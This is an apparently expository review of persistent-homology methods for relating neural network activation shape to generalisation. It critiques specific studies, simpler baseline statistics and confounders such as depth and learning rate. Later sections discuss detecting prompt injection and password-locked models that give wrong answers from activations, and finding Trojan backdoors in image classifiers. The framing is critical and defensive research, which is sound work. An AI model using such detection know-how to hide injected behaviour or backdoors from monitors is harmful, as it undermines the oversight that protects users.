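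The first step holds in only one direction. Two neurons cannot be closer than the longest edge on the path that joins them in the minimum spanning tree. Otherwise, replacing that edge with a direct link would shorten the tree. If every death is at least 0.6, no two neurons correlate above 0.4. A high average death with a small spread therefore rules out many strong correlations, but a low average is much weaker evidence that strong correlations are common. In the earlier invented network of identical pairs, the average death was only 0.5, although each neuron was uncorrelated with almost all the others.

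The second and third steps are reasonable within a single layer. If two neurons in a layer always give the same output, removing one and adding its outgoing weights to the other's would leave the network's output unchanged, so the duplicate adds no expressive power. But the functional graph includes neurons from all layers, and a weak correlation between an early neuron and a late one may only reflect how much the layers in between transform the signal. Adding layers changes the mix of same-layer and cross-layer pairs, which may partly explain why the diagrams separate networks by depth.

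An extreme case shows why the fourth step does not follow. A layer could have 2,000 neurons that each respond to a different one of 2,000 training images and to no other. Any two neurons would correlate at about −0.0005, so every H0 death within the layer would be 0.9995. The features would be about as distinct as possible, and the next layer could use them to give the images any labels. But the network would have just memorised its training images, so it could only guess the labels of new ones.

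Trained networks do more than memorise their training data, and greater capacity does not always lead to overfitting. Ballester and colleagues cite influential work showing that classical theories fail to explain why large networks generalise so well. That removes one reason to expect a more expressive network to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but gives no reason to expect a smaller one. A network can also have a small gap because it performs poorly on both training and test data. One that guesses at random among ten classes scores about 10 per cent on both sets of images, so its gap is close to zero. Ballester and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that training accuracy is generally high.

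Their accounts of H1 and H0 can conflict. They associate long-lived loops with groups of neurons that work together but have learned different features, and therefore with better generalisation. Suppose that neighbours in the earlier ring of four neurons correlated at 0.4 instead of 0.6. The average H0 death would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, which on their account suggests a smaller generalisation gap. But the loop's lifetime would shrink from 0.3 to 0.1, which suggests a larger gap. Without a rule for weighing the two, their explanation can fit either result.

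The best SVHN model did not use H0, so the argument about spanning trees cannot explain its success. Any explanation of the score of 0.93 has to come from the account of loops, which is less developed.

### Do more loops mean better generalisation?

The three studies measured different things, so they can seem to disagree about whether loops are a good sign. None of their main results concerns the total number of loops.

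| Study | Networks compared | What went with better generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Corneanu and colleagues, 2019 | One network at different epochs | Loop count peaks at stronger correlations |
| Corneanu and colleagues, 2020 | Many trained networks | Longer lifetimes and lower midlives |
| Ballester and colleagues, 2022 | Networks of the same depth | Higher and less spread-out deaths |
| Ballester and colleagues, 2022 | All SVHN networks together | Lower average death |

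The first two rows are consistent with each other. Loops among more strongly correlated neurons are born at smaller distances, which tends to lower their midlives. In the 2020 paper, Corneanu and colleagues interpret the lifetime result to mean that a network overfits less when its functional graph contains larger holes. This claim concerns the size of the holes, and adding many tiny loops would lower the average lifetime.

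The second and third rows can both be true, even though lower midlives seem to imply lower deaths. A loop's death equals its midlife plus half its lifetime, so if midlives fall and lifetimes grow, deaths can move either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that loops last from 0.5 to 0.6 on average in a network with a large gap, and from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.3 to 0.7 in two networks with smaller gaps. Both networks with smaller gaps have longer lifetimes and lower midlives, but the average death is lower in the first of them and higher in the second. Births have to fall in either case, so the average birth would be better for comparing the studies.

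The last two rows still disagree, and the difference comes from whether the analyst compares networks of the same depth. The 2020 results may have a similar problem with the amount of training data, which Corneanu and colleagues varied on purpose. Less data usually means a larger generalisation gap, so part of their correlation could reflect how the amount of data affects the loops.

Results on input point clouds, such as the falling Betti numbers that Naitzat and colleagues observed, do not establish whether more loops among neurons predict better or worse generalisation. The holes counted in those results lie among the inputs of a class, and they can disappear while the loops among neurons multiply.

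### Related studies and what a replication would need

*Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021) builds its graphs from a network's weights instead of its activations, and measures how far the persistence diagram moves from one training step to the next. Although it sounds like a replication of the work on activations, its results don't change the evidence about them.

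More recent experiments with functional graphs do not test the association either. Songdechakraiwut and Wu compared image classifiers trained in different ways, but average accuracy did not differ between the kinds of training. Malhotra and colleagues used input point clouds, so their study does not show whether average deaths or lifetimes among neurons predict a language model's performance on new data.

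Ballester and colleagues published their code with the 2024 journal version of their paper, which also mentions a later training penalty based on the result. Their networks came from a competition with eight tasks, but they used only the two that were public when it opened. An analyst could test the findings directly on the other six by choosing the summary and the expected sign of the association in advance, then checking whether the association holds among networks of the same depth.

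## Ruling out simpler statistics and shared causes

Even if a replication confirms that the average death predicts the generalisation gap, even on new networks, the average death may not explain the gap. It might only reflect a simpler quantity that predicts the gap just as well, in which case the topology adds nothing. An analyst can check for this by comparing the average death with simpler statistics. The average death and the gap might also share a cause, as a barometer's reading and a storm do. An analyst can check for that by comparing networks in which the cause is the same.

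### A summary of weights that came down to their variance

Restatement has already caught out one well-known summary, neural persistence, which Rieck and colleagues introduced in 2019 as a measure of a network's complexity. It describes weights, not activations. To compute it for one layer, the analyst treats the layer's inputs and outputs as vertices and each weight as an edge, and divides each weight's absolute value by the largest in the network. The edges then enter from strongest to weakest, and the analyst keeps each edge that joins two separate components. The kept edges form a maximum spanning tree, the counterpart of the minimum spanning tree behind H0. If their weights are w, the layer's neural persistence is

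√(1 + Σ(1 − w)²),

rescaled so that layers of different sizes are comparable. The network's value is the average over its layers.

In principle, this number depends on where the large weights are. For example, a hypothetical layer has three inputs and three outputs, with four weights of 1 and five of 0.1. If the large weights connect two inputs to the same two outputs, the fourth closes a cycle and is left out of the tree. The tree then has three large weights and two small ones, and the formula gives 1.62. If the large weights form a chain, all four enter the tree and the formula gives 1.35. The variance of the weights is the same in both cases.

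Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, tested whether such arrangements matter in trained networks. They trained 1,440 networks with two to four layers on images of handwritten characters and clothing, then shuffled the weights within each layer. Shuffling preserves the variance of the weights but destroys any arrangement. In layers after the first, it usually changed neural persistence by less than 0.02, about as much as retraining from a different random start. None of the 144 statistical tests on these layers detected a difference between the original and shuffled weights, whereas 60 of the 72 tests on first layers did. Each test compared only 20 networks, so the tests may have missed small effects.

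Neural persistence in deep networks was roughly a linear function of the logarithm of the variance of the weights, because their arrangement had no effect. The fit was even closer in single-layer classifiers, where the logarithm of the variance accounted for about 99 per cent of the differences in neural persistence between networks trained on the same dataset. Arrangement did matter in these classifiers, since shuffling the weights changed their neural persistence a great deal. But classifiers trained on the same images tend to have their large weights in the same places, so only the variance distinguished them.

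The variance was also just as useful for deciding when to stop training. Rieck and colleagues had proposed basing that decision on the growth of neural persistence. When Girrbach and colleagues used the variance instead, training lasted two epochs longer on average and test accuracy was slightly higher. They also designed a replacement for neural persistence, called deep graph persistence, which follows paths through the whole network. It does not track the variance, but it was no better for deciding when to stop.

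### What an activation summary has to beat

This result does not automatically apply to activations, because a functional graph uses different edges and distances. But a similar argument does apply. Every distance in the graph is computed from a correlation, so a persistence summary, even one of loops, contains no information that the correlation matrix lacks. It can only improve on other statistics by condensing that information more usefully.

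In H0, the obvious simpler alternative is the average distance from each neuron to its nearest neighbour, which can never exceed the average death. If the minimum spanning tree is rooted at the neuron whose nearest neighbour is closest, every other neuron has its own edge leading back towards the root. That edge is at least as long as the distance to the neuron's nearest neighbour. Girrbach and colleagues use the same argument to bound neural persistence by the largest weight in each row and column. Before attributing an H0 result to topology, researchers should therefore test each neuron's strongest correlation, averaged over neurons, as an alternative explanation.

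Other simpler statistics measure how many independent directions the activations vary in. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) describes two, both based on singular values, which measure the strength of each direction. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Both equal the number of directions when all directions are equally strong, and 1 when all the variation is in a single direction. Stable rank depends mainly on the strongest direction, while effective rank depends on how strength is distributed across all of them.

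The earlier examples of the ring of four neurons and the triangle with neuron D attached make a convenient test because they have the same six correlation values in different arrangements. The table assumes that every neuron has the same variance.

| Statistic | Ring | Triangle with D attached |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average distance to nearest neighbour | 0.40 | 0.40 |
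| Average H0 death | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stable rank | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| Effective rank | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Loops in H1 | 1 | 0 |

H1, which measures loops, clearly separates the two arrangements, while effective rank separates them slightly and H0 does not separate them at all. H1 is therefore more likely than H0 to add information beyond simple statistics. This makes the H1-only model that did best on SVHN more interesting than a model based on average deaths. Only experiments can show whether loops add anything useful about the generalisation gap.

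H0 can capture structure that the mean correlation misses. In the earlier network of identical pairs, the mean correlation was close to that of unrelated neurons, but the average death was 0.5 instead of 1. However, counting near-duplicate neurons would also have revealed the pairs and been easier to interpret.

For a fair comparison, the analyst first predicts the gap from simple statistics, such as the mean correlation, the average nearest-neighbour distance and the effective rank. The analyst then adds the persistence summaries and measures how much the error falls on networks not used to fit the model. Ballester and colleagues compared their summaries with winning competition entries, not with averages of the same correlations, so their results don't show whether the summaries improve on predictions from simple statistics.

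The analyst can also adapt Girrbach's shuffle by randomly reassigning the correlations among the pairs of neurons and recomputing the diagram. This preserves the mean and every other property of the list of correlations, but destroys their arrangement. Real activation vectors might be unable to produce the shuffled correlations, though the software can still compute a diagram from them. If the shuffled summaries predict the gap as well as the originals, the arrangement did not contribute to the prediction.

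In *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*, Gogulapati (2026) compared persistence summaries of point clouds of weights with conventional measurements such as distances, effective rank, loss and the size of the weights. He trained 15 small networks on pictures of clothing: five with correct labels, five with one fixed set of random labels, and five with new random labels in every epoch. A classifier then had to identify the kind of training from measurements taken in the first five epochs. It got 9 of the 15 networks right using persistence summaries, 10 using conventional measurements and 9 using both, where guessing would average 5. These scores differ by only one network, and each classifier had 12 training examples for as many as 1,184 measurements, so the experiment could hardly have detected a real benefit from persistence summaries. The design is still worth repeating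 with more networks.

Sometimes the same paper reports a simpler statistic that also correlates with the outcome. *Topological Signatures of ReLU Neural Network Activation Patterns* (2025) studies the cells into which a ReLU network divides its input space. The network is linear within each cell. In a network trained to model an oscillator, the Betti numbers, which count topological features such as holes, correlated with the training loss, but so did the number of cells. Without a comparison of the two, the correlation gives no particular reason to attribute the relationship to topology rather than to the number of cells.

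### Holding a shared cause fixed

A summary can pass all these comparisons and still fail to explain the gap, because something else affects both. In the work of Ballester and colleagues, depth is the obvious candidate, since the networks clustered by depth. A partial correlation estimates the association that remains between two quantities once a third is held fixed. The analyst predicts the summary from depth, predicts the gap from depth, and correlates the two sets of errors. With s for the summary, g for the gap and h for depth, this equals

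r(s, g given h) = [r(s, g) − r(s, h) r(g, h)] / √[(1 − r(s, h)²)(1 − r(g, h)²)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the summary correlates with the gap at 0.80 and with depth at 0.90, and that the gap correlates with depth at 0.85. The numerator is 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.035 and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.2775) ≈ 0.23, so the partial correlation is about 0.15. On its own, the summary accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the gap, but only about 2 per cent of the variance that depth leaves unexplained.

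With the summary held fixed instead, depth still correlates with the gap at about 0.50. Depth therefore predicts much about the gap that the summary does not, while the summary adds little once depth is known. This suggests that depth affects the gap mostly in ways the summary does not capture.

If the summary correlated with depth at 0.80 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would rise from 0.15 to 0.38. The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. With 54 networks, as in the SVHN task, a 95 per cent interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.12 to 0.41. The formula removes only a linear effect of depth. With just three depths, comparing networks within each depth is safer.

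A low partial correlation does not prove the summary is irrelevant. Depth might affect the gap by changing how neurons correlate, and a summary computed from a small sample of neurons would measure that change with error. The error would make the summary seem less important and depth, which the analyst knows exactly, seem more important. A high partial correlation does not prove causation either, because the formula adjusts only for the variables the analyst includes.

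### Learning rate as a shared cause

The most thorough check for shared causes concerns training trajectories, not activations. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) treated a network's weights at each training step as one point and used H0 to estimate the fractal dimension of the path these points trace. Under certain assumptions, they proved an upper bound on the generalisation error that rises with this dimension. In their experiments, the dimension correlated with the error.

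The estimate depends on how the total H0 lifetime grows as one samples more points from the path. If the total for n points grows as nᵐ, the estimated dimension is 1/(1 − m). For points along a smooth curve, the total soon levels off near the curve's length, so m is 0 and the dimension is 1. For points that fill a square, the total grows roughly as √n, so m is about 1/2 and the dimension is about 2.

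Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested the claim by training networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size is the number of training examples used per step. After a network had converged, they recorded 5,000 more steps and estimated two fractal dimensions from them. One used the Euclidean distance between weights. The other used a distance from Dupuis and colleagues (2023), based on how differently two settings of the weights performed on each training example.

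They also tried two much simpler predictors, the norm of the final weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap. The housing networks predict prices, so their gap is a difference in loss instead of accuracy.

| Network and data | Euclidean dimension | Loss-based dimension | Norm of weights | Learning rate / batch size |
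|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, housing | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, housing | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, digits | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

The norm correlated more strongly with the gap than either dimension did in every row. The ratio, which the researcher chooses before training, also did so on the image tasks. But a simple statistic can predict better than a topological one without explaining anything. The norm is not a good explanation of the gap, because a larger norm went with a larger gap on the housing data and a smaller gap on the image tasks.

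Tan and colleagues then computed partial correlations for each batch size, controlling for the learning rate. In most cases, they could no longer detect a correlation between the Euclidean dimension and the gap. Exceptions included the seven-layer network on digits, where the correlation was still 0.81 at the smallest batch size but only 0.19 at the largest. The learning rate is a plausible shared cause because it directly affects the spacing of the points on the trajectory.

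The loss-based dimension kept a detectable correlation more often, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be the better measure. But on the housing data, the correlation that remained after the adjustment was clearly negative in 7 of 12 cases, reaching −0.82. The theory predicts a positive correlation, so these results count against it.

Further tests looked for any kind of dependence, not only a steady rise or fall. On digits, 20 of 24 tests found no sign that the dimension and the gap were related once learning rate and batch size were fixed, though this doesn't prove that they are unrelated. On housing, most tests found a relation, but it may not be causal, so these results are consistent with the claim but don't establish it.

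Tan and colleagues also trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorised them, then continued on the true labels, which is known to produce networks that generalise poorly. The five-layer network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 then had larger generalisation gaps but lower dimensions. The theory predicts that larger gaps come with higher dimensions, as they did for AlexNet.

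In another experiment, they widened a convolutional network step by step. Its test accuracy showed double descent, an effect in which performance improves, worsens and then improves again as a network grows. The Euclidean dimension followed a similar pattern, but the generalisation gap changed steadily in one direction, so the dimension did not track the gap it was supposed to predict.

These results do not refute the bound, because an upper bound can rise while the gap it limits falls. Tan and colleagues suspect that another term in the bound, which measures how much the trajectory depends on the training data, may be the larger one. To match the theory's assumptions, they used plain training with a constant learning rate and no explicit regularisation, and they could not identify when the dimension fails. For activations, the study offers a method and a reason for caution but no direct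 evidence, since a summary of activations may depend on different settings.

### Normal and adversarial prompts in language models

Linear probes are the natural simpler alternative to persistence summaries of language models. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations and classifies each input by whether the sum exceeds a cut-off. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compared the two methods on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document the model reads. They used six models released in 2023 and 2024, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Each data point was a layer's activations at the last token of one prompt.

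For each layer, the researchers drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal prompts and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones, and reduced each sample's persistence diagram to a vector of summaries. A logistic regression on these vectors classified every test sample correctly. In Mistral 7B, the best linear probe scored 99.5 per cent on the first layer examined and 100 per cent on the other four.

The comparison favours persistent homology, because it classifies a sample of 4,096 prompts while a probe classifies a single prompt. If a probe were right only 55 per cent of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote over 4,096 prompts would still almost never be wrong. The samples must also overlap heavily, since 64 separate ones would need 262,144 prompts of each kind and the dataset has about 62,000 in all. But overlap does not fully explain the results, because in the middle and last layers, 30 samples of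 100 prompts of each kind were enough for perfect classification.

Fay and colleagues accept that probes separate the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, but argue that probes "do not explain what distinguishes these representations geometrically". They say that poisoned prompts "compress" the representation. The points lie further apart, which raises the average H0 death, and they form fewer loops, which last longer. A probe's weights do not provide this information, and a description can be valuable even when it does not improve prediction.

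They make a stronger claim when they present this shape as the structural basis of the separability. Adding the same large vector to every poisoned activation would let a linear probe easily separate the two kinds of prompt, but would not change the distances within either cloud, so both diagrams would stay the same. Conversely, two clouds with the same centre but different spreads have different diagrams, and a linear probe may do little better than chance on them. A probe depends on where the clouds lie relative to each other, which cannot be recovered from diagrams computed for each cloud separately.

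The topological description may also reduce to something simpler. The average H0 death was the most informative summary in every layer of Mistral, and for Euclidean distances it mainly measures spread. In a separate analysis of differences between activations, Fay and colleagues found that the average cosine distance, which ignores vector length, was also usually higher for poisoned prompts in the deeper layers. They point out that H0 and H1 summaries were strongly correlated and that they dropped redundant ones, so loops, which H1 measures, could still matter, but it is hard to claim that they add anything beyond H0.

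The number of loops is better evidence of a change in shape, since rescaling does not affect it. It fell in most models, but not consistently in the largest, and it rose in the last layer of the smallest. Even where it fell, the cause could be a change in the number of directions along which the points vary. One could check this by generating random point clouds with the same means, variances and correlations between coordinates as the real ones. If the random clouds show the same fall, effective rank or a similar statistic may be enough to describe the fall.

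A second experiment used two models fine-tuned to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password. Persistence summaries again perfectly separated activations with the password from those without it, but the direction of the difference varied. In Mistral's first layer, activations were more spread out without the password than with it, and in the last layer they were less spread out. A classifier can therefore detect both attacks, but this is a much weaker similarity than a shared geometric signature.

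Fay and colleagues also ran a control that rules out one simple explanation, the distribution of values within each layer. They plotted each coordinate of the internal state as a point, using its values in two consecutive layers, and found that the loops in these plots differed between normal and poisoned prompts. When they shuffled the coordinates in Mistral, the difference disappeared, even though shuffling preserves the distribution within each layer. But shuffling also destroys the ordinary correlation between the two layers, so that correlation could still account for the result.

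The content of the prompts may be a shared cause in the main experiment. Poisoned prompts contain an additional task, often taken from a collection of harmful requests, so they differ from normal prompts both in their text and in how the model handles them. A probe was already 99.5 per cent accurate in the first layer, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the text. Comparing poisoned prompts with prompts that contain a harmless extra task of similar length would help to separate the effect of the text from the effect of how the model handles it.

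Comparing poisoned prompts with one another isolates the model's behaviour better than comparing them with normal prompts, because all poisoned prompts contain an injected task. Fay and colleagues sorted them by whether the model carried out the hidden instruction, ignored it or refused it. In the middle layers, variation around each point was spread more evenly across directions than for normal prompts when the model carried out or ignored the instruction, and less evenly when it refused. They measured this by applying principal component analysis to each point's 30 nearest neighbours, without computing any homology.

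## Tracing a diagram back to neurons and outputs

A persistence summary can outperform simpler statistics and still correlate with behaviour after adjustment for shared causes, without showing what it refers to in the network. To explain behaviour with it, an analyst has to trace a point in the persistence diagram to particular neurons, and then trace those neurons to the output. Neither step is automatic, because two networks can share a diagram but behave differently, or behave identically despite having different diagrams.

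### Two small changes to a network

Suppose a classifier with ten output units labels 95 per cent of its test images correctly. If we move each output unit's incoming weights and bias to the next unit, and the last unit's to the first, every label shifts by one, so that, for example, images once labelled "class 3" are now labelled "class 4". The network can be right only on images it used to get wrong, so its accuracy is at most 5 per cent. The diagram stays the same because, as in the earlier swap of the "cat" and "dog" outputs, the activation vectors only change places.

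The shift also changes the generalisation gap. If training accuracy was 100 per cent, the gap was 5 percentage points before the shift. Afterwards, training accuracy is 0 and test accuracy is between 0 and 5 per cent, so the gap is between −5 and 0 percentage points.

It is just as easy to change the diagram without changing the behaviour. If we add two units to the earlier ring of four neurons, uncorrelated with the ring and with each other, and set their outgoing weights to zero, the network's output stays identical on every input. But each new unit joins the rest at distance 1, so the H0 deaths become 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1, and their average rises from 0.40 to 0.64. Adding two near-copies of neuron A with zero outgoing weights would instead lower the average to about 0.24. Similarly, adding a second ring with zero outgoing weights, uncorrelated with the first, would double the number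 of loops.

The diagram does not even determine the correlations. If the correlation between B and D falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the loop still closes at 0.7, when the edge between A and C enters, so the diagram stays the same. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (2018) gives other examples of differently shaped point clouds with the same persistent homology. Some diagrams could have come from only one arrangement of points, and *Fibers of point cloud persistence* (2024) studies when this happens. Even then, the arrangement would not show which output unit stands for which class.

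### Why trained networks may be different

A defender can reply that ordinary training would not produce networks like these, since the shifted classifier would have an enormous training error. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks weights during training, also tends to leave neurons that don't affect the output with constant activations, and the analyst drops constant neurons. Trained networks are a small, unusual subset of possible networks, and within it a summary may still carry information about behaviour. The correlations that Ballester and colleagues found are evidence that it sometimes does.

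Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this reply can go in the simple case of linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ by Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden activations. This leaves so much freedom that they could make a network solve a task about a hierarchy of items with hidden activations that traced the outline of an elephant.

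Some requirements remove most of this freedom. If the sum of the squared weights must be as small as possible, the training data determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. Braun and colleagues also show that a network's representations must reflect the task if it is to withstand noise in its weights, but not if it only has to withstand noise in its inputs or achieve a low generalisation error. Their simulations of nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.

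This supports the defender's reply, with two qualifications. First, good generalisation alone does not determine the shape of the activations. If a summary correlates with the generalisation gap, part of the reason must be how training selects among networks that compute the same function, and an explanation has to include that selection.

The other is that the result concerns similarities between inputs, so it protects input point clouds better than neuron point clouds. Suppose two uncorrelated hidden neurons have outputs a and b, with variances of 4 and 1 (invented numbers). Replacing them with neurons whose outputs are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and having the next layer undo the change, preserves the distances between inputs and the size of the weights. But the two neurons now correlate at 0.6, so the distance between them has fallen from 1 to 0.4. A ReLU network rules out most such rotations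 because ReLU acts on each neuron separately.

### From a death to two neurons

Tracing is simplest in H0. Unless there are ties, each death corresponds to one edge of the minimum spanning tree, and so to the two neurons that edge connects. The analyst can look up which layers those neurons belong to and which images activate them.

The pair of neurons that determines a death is easy to find, but readers can over-interpret it. Suppose two groups of 1,000 neurons merge at a distance of 0.5. That is the distance between the two closest neurons from different groups, and neither may be typical of its group. If one of them were missing from the sample, the next closest pair would determine the death instead, perhaps at 0.501, and the diagram would hardly change.

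### From a loop to many possible cycles

A point in H1 does not identify a single set of neurons. To locate the loop, the analyst chooses a representative cycle, a closed chain of edges around the hole, and usually many such cycles exist.

We can add a neuron F to the ring, at distance 0.4 from A and B and 0.7 from C and D. Real activation vectors could produce these distances. At 0.4, the four sides of the ring appear together with the edges AF and FB, and the triangle ABF fills immediately. The hole in the middle stays open until 0.7, so H1 still has the single point (0.4, 0.7). One cycle around the hole goes directly from A to B and then through C and D, while another goes from A to B through F first. These cycles differ only by the boundary of the filled triangle, so they count as the same loop, and the diagram doesn't determine whether F belongs to it.

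*Essential Simplices Dominate in Harmonic Representatives of One-Dimensional Persistent Classes* (Basu, Guzmán-Sáenz and Parida, 2026) offers a way to separate a loop's essential edges, which appear in every valid cycle, from its optional ones. It also uses the harmonic representative, which gives each edge a weight and makes the sum of the squared weights as small as possible.

| Edges | Direct cycle | Cycle through F | Harmonic representative |
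|---|---|---|---|
| BC, CD, DA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| AF, FB | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The harmonic weights divide between the two routes as an electric current would, with less going the longer way. BC, CD and DA are essential and have the largest weights. Basu and colleagues prove that essential edges have the largest weights in any loop, provided that no other loop is born at the same threshold, but they show that the equivalent claim can fail for cavities.

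A loop may have no essential edges. If every side of the ring had a neuron like F beside it, each side would be avoidable. Large networks often contain many near-duplicate neurons, so this could well be common, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Cycles for the same loop can also differ by much more than one neuron. Suppose a second hole opens while a first is still open, and the first closes before the second. A cycle around both holes is then as valid for the second loop as a cycle around the second hole alone. *Minimal Cycle Representatives in Persistent Homology using Linear Programming* (Li, Thompson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this kind of substitution. An analyst who takes whatever cycle the software returns could therefore interpret neurons from a different part of the network.

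### Choosing the best cycle

The usual remedy is to pick the cycle that is smallest in some sense. Each definition of "smallest" brings its own assumption about neurons.

| Choice | What it minimises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest edges | Number of links in the cycle | Strong and weak correlations count equally |
| Shortest length | Sum of the distances along the cycle | Adding correlation distances makes sense |
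| Smallest filling | Number or total area of the triangles that fill the hole | The filling has a meaning for neurons |
| Harmonic | Sum of the squared weights | Every edge is equally important |

The second assumption is doubtful for 1 − |corr|. Suppose a cycle can go from one neuron to another directly, at distance 0.7, or through a third neuron, in two steps of 0.3. The detour is shorter, at 0.6, so the cycle includes the third neuron. With √(1 − corr²), the direct route is 0.95 and the detour is 1.43, so the cycle excludes it. Areas are even more doubtful, because three neurons in an earlier example had distances of 1, 0.29 and 0.29, and no triangle has sides of those lengths.

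Finding the smallest cycle can also take a long time. *Persistent 1-Cycles* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. *Computing Minimal Persistent Cycles* (2019) shows that the problem is hard for loops that eventually close but tractable for loops that never do. Every loop in a complete functional graph closes, so the hard case applies. *Persistent Cycle Representatives and Generalized Landscapes for Codimension 1 Persistent Homology* (2025) describes an efficient way to find cycles with the smallest filling, but for loops the method requires points in a plane, and a functional graph rarely fits in one.

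In practice, the problem is often manageable. Li and colleagues allowed edges to have fractional weights, which turns the search for a minimal cycle into a linear program, a standard type of problem that is much easier to solve. Almost all the solutions still had weights of −1, 0 or 1, so allowing fractions made little difference. On most of their datasets, improving the cycles took longer than computing them. Their results for random graphs differed from those for point clouds, and it is unclear which would be the better guide to correlations between neurons.

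An analyst can also locate a loop by a single simplex instead of a whole cycle. *Explainable topological data analysis using persistence heatmaps* (2025) points out that, besides a representative cycle, a persistence algorithm provides the edge that creates each loop and the triangle that ends it. According to *Homology-Preserving Dimensionality Reduction via Adaptive Mapper and Landmark Isomap* (2026), methods that reconstruct cycles can become unstable when loops lie close together, while the triangle that ends a loop gives a more reliable location. That location is less precise, however, since in the ring the triangle ACD misses neuron B.

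None of these criteria refers to the network's output. The shortest cycle is a ring of strongly correlated neurons, and there is no general reason for those neurons to matter more to the output than neurons on a longer cycle. A paper that interprets a traced cycle should at least report whether other choices give the same neurons, and which edges are essential.

### A loop that looks like a backdoor

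The most direct attempt to trace loops to neurons comes from research on Trojan attacks, in which an attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives them a false label. The trained network then behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the functional graphs of attacked and clean image classifiers, using 1 − corr as the distance. It criticised Corneanu and colleagues for feeding persistence summaries into a regression without asking what the loops were.

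They found a statistically significant difference between the diagrams of attacked and clean networks, then traced the most persistent loops. In attacked networks, these loops contained "short cuts", strong correlations between neurons near the input and neurons near the output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) shows such a loop in an attacked ResNet-18 and interprets it the same way. This interpretation is plausible because the network has to change its output as soon as an early layer detects the trigger.

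This method locates neurons and produces a specific hypothesis about them. But a "short cut" is a correlation. If some of the inputs carry the trigger, an early neuron that detects it and the output unit for the false label will rise and fall together, even if the signal between them passes through every layer. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the cycles are not unique, and they used one extraction method. Their case would be stronger if the short cuts were essential edges, and stronger still if removing the traced neurons disabled the backdoor.

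They also prove that an attacked and a clean network can have very different diagrams, with a bottleneck distance of at least 0.9. The proof constructs one such pair, with two hidden layers of four neurons each. It doesn't show that the difference arises in every attacked network or that the loop carries out the attack.

### Subgraphs of a single forward pass

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, built a graph for each input from the network's actual connections instead of from correlations. The strength of an edge is |w × h|, where w is the connection's weight and h is the activation of the neuron the edge leaves. They added the edges from strongest to weakest and used H0 to record how separate pieces of the network merged.

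This has two advantages over the functional graph. It describes a single forward pass, so it avoids the objection that a diagram needs many runs. Each component also corresponds to a definite subgraph of neurons and connections, because the strengths almost never tie. Gebhart and colleagues used only H0 because they found it less clear what loops would mean for classification.

To test whether the subgraphs carry information about the task, they trained a standard classifier to identify an image from its subgraphs alone. They then gave the classifier adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make the network fail. The network misclassified all of them.

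| Images and activation function | Network's accuracy | Accuracy from subgraphs | True class recovered from adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU | 97.6% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| Digits, sigmoid | 88.8% | 89.1% | 83.4% |
| Clothing, ReLU | 90.0% | 89.3% | 80.3% |
| Clothing, sigmoid | 80.2% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

They conclude that the network still contains information about the true class when it gives the wrong answer. That is probably right, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because the graph includes the input pixels and an adversarial image still looks like the original. Simple classifiers applied directly to the pixels of handwritten digits also score around 90 per cent. The subgraphs may therefore succeed because they contain much of the image, and a version without the first layer would be a fairer test of what the network has computed.

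Gebhart and colleagues also examined how adversarial images fool the network. If the changes worked by adding features of the wrong class, the edges they added to the subgraph should resemble those in the subgraphs of ordinary images of that class. The researchers found no such resemblance. They propose that the changes travel along the subgraph of the original image and alter what happens in later layers.

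The subgraphs identify neurons and connections, but a strong edge may have no effect on the output. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2 and connect to the same neuron with weights of 3 and −3. Both edges have a strength of 6 and enter the graph early, but their contributions of 6 and −6 cancel. The experiments classify and compare subgraphs without removing any part of them, so the results do not show which edges the output depends on.

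### Clusters of inputs

*HOLE* instead traces H0 to inputs. Its clusters consist of labelled images or words, and its charts show which classes merge as the threshold rises. It leaves out loops because it has no example yet of loops helping to interpret a classifier.

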